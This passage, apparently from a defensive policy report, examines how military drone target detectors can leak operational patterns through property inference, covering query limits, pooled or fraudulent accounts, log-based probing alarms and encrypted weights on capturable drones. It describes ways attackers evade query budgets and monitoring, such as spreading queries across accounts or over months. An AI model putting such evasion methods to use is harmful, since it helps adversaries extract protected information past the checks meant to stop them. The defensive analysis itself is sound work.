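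Limiting queries protects individual training records better than it protects operational patterns. Checking whether 10,000 candidate images were in the training data takes at least 10,000 queries, so a limit of a few hundred is a real obstacle. A pattern can take far fewer queries to find. The detector in the earlier example finds 80% of howitzers in daylight pictures taken from the side, but 15% in thermal ones. Testing it on 20 pictures of each kind would show a gap of about five standard errors, and any limit that leaves room for ordinary work would allow those 40 queries.

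Observers can also split their queries across several accounts. Brännvall and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic about campaigns to copy its models. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Fake accounts are harder to open on a military platform, where the ministry vets companies, but five colleagues at one company can easily pool the answers they receive. The query budget should therefore apply to the whole company.

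The ministry can restrict which pictures users submit as well as how many. DARE UK gives the example of a medical model that accepts only data about real patients. A military server could accept only pictures digitally signed by the force's own cameras, which would keep out an analyst's collection of test pictures. Developers would need an exemption because they have to try new pictures. DARE UK also recommends that an outside party test any limits on queries.

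Query logs may reveal systematic probing. Suspicious signs include long runs of nearly identical pictures, or a set that covers every combination of target, sensor and angle equally. Honest developers send similar queries when they look for faults, so alarms are of little use for monitoring developers, and the ministry should assume that developers will learn where the model is weak. Alarms work better for drone operators and analysts, whose queries normally follow events at the front, but most alarms may still be false. If two of 1,000 users are probing and the alarm flags both of them and 2% of the rest, investigators have to check about 22 people to find the two. A patient observer could also spread the queries over months to avoid detection.

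Even if the ministry shuts down a query service, someone who saved the answers can apply a better attack to them later.

### Devices the enemy may capture

Query limits enforced by a server do not apply to a model running on a captured drone. To protect the model, the ministry can encrypt its weights and load the key just before take-off, into memory that is erased when the power fails. If the battery is dead when an enemy finds the drone, the weights are unreadable. But a drone that comes down with its power on still holds the key, and researchers have extracted keys from commercial server chips with cheap equipment, so encryption may only delay a capable enemy.

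Setting the key to expire a few hours after take-off is more practical than erasing it whenever the radio link drops, because erasing it would disable drones that have to work under jamming. With a key that expires, an enemy can't spend weeks showing the camera pictures and recording how the drone reacts. But the clock has to resist tampering, and a crew whose flight is delayed needs a way to renew the key.

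Because any of these locks can fail, reviewers should assume before release that the enemy will eventually obtain the weights of every model deployed on a drone. The developer can also train each model only on the targets its mission requires. If a target's label is merely hidden from the drone's display, the weights still contain what the model learned about that target.

### What official guidance covers

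In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners including their British counterpart published *AI Data Security*. It recommends recording where data came from, signing and encrypting the data, controlling access, and using techniques such as differential privacy. These measures protect files and individual records. Its recommendation that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input could extend to operational patterns. But for a detector trained on secret footage, this rule would make every box the detector draws on a soldier's screen secret, and it doesn't help a reviewer judge what the model reveals.

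The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses patterns more directly. It lists property inference separately from membership inference and reconstruction, and notes that differential privacy has worked poorly against it. As a catalogue, it sets no pass marks. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) compared its own list of attack types with NIST's taxonomy and, separately, with ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks from the non-profit MITRE, and found property inference in the taxonomy but not in ATLAS. A security team that planned its tests from ATLAS alone could therefore check for leaked records but miss leaked patterns.

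The US defence department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the department's approval process for computer systems to AI. A system's owner selects safeguards, assessors test them, and a senior official authorises the system. A release review would fit into the testing stage, but assessors would probably look for a pattern only if the owner had listed it as a risk.

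Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) advises developers to check that users can't work out non-public aspects of the training data from a model's outputs. This wording is broad enough to include patterns such as a gap in thermal coverage. The code also recommends limiting how often users can query a model. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 calls for shared testing across the alliance but gives no procedures for measuring leakage.

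The July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymous data from European data-protection authorities cover AI models and call for testing, as Brännvall and colleagues explain. Such a test checks whether someone could learn a fact about a person that depends on that person's own data. The guidelines deliberately allow conclusions about the population at large, so a model could meet this standard for every soldier in the footage and still reveal where an army has no thermal cameras.
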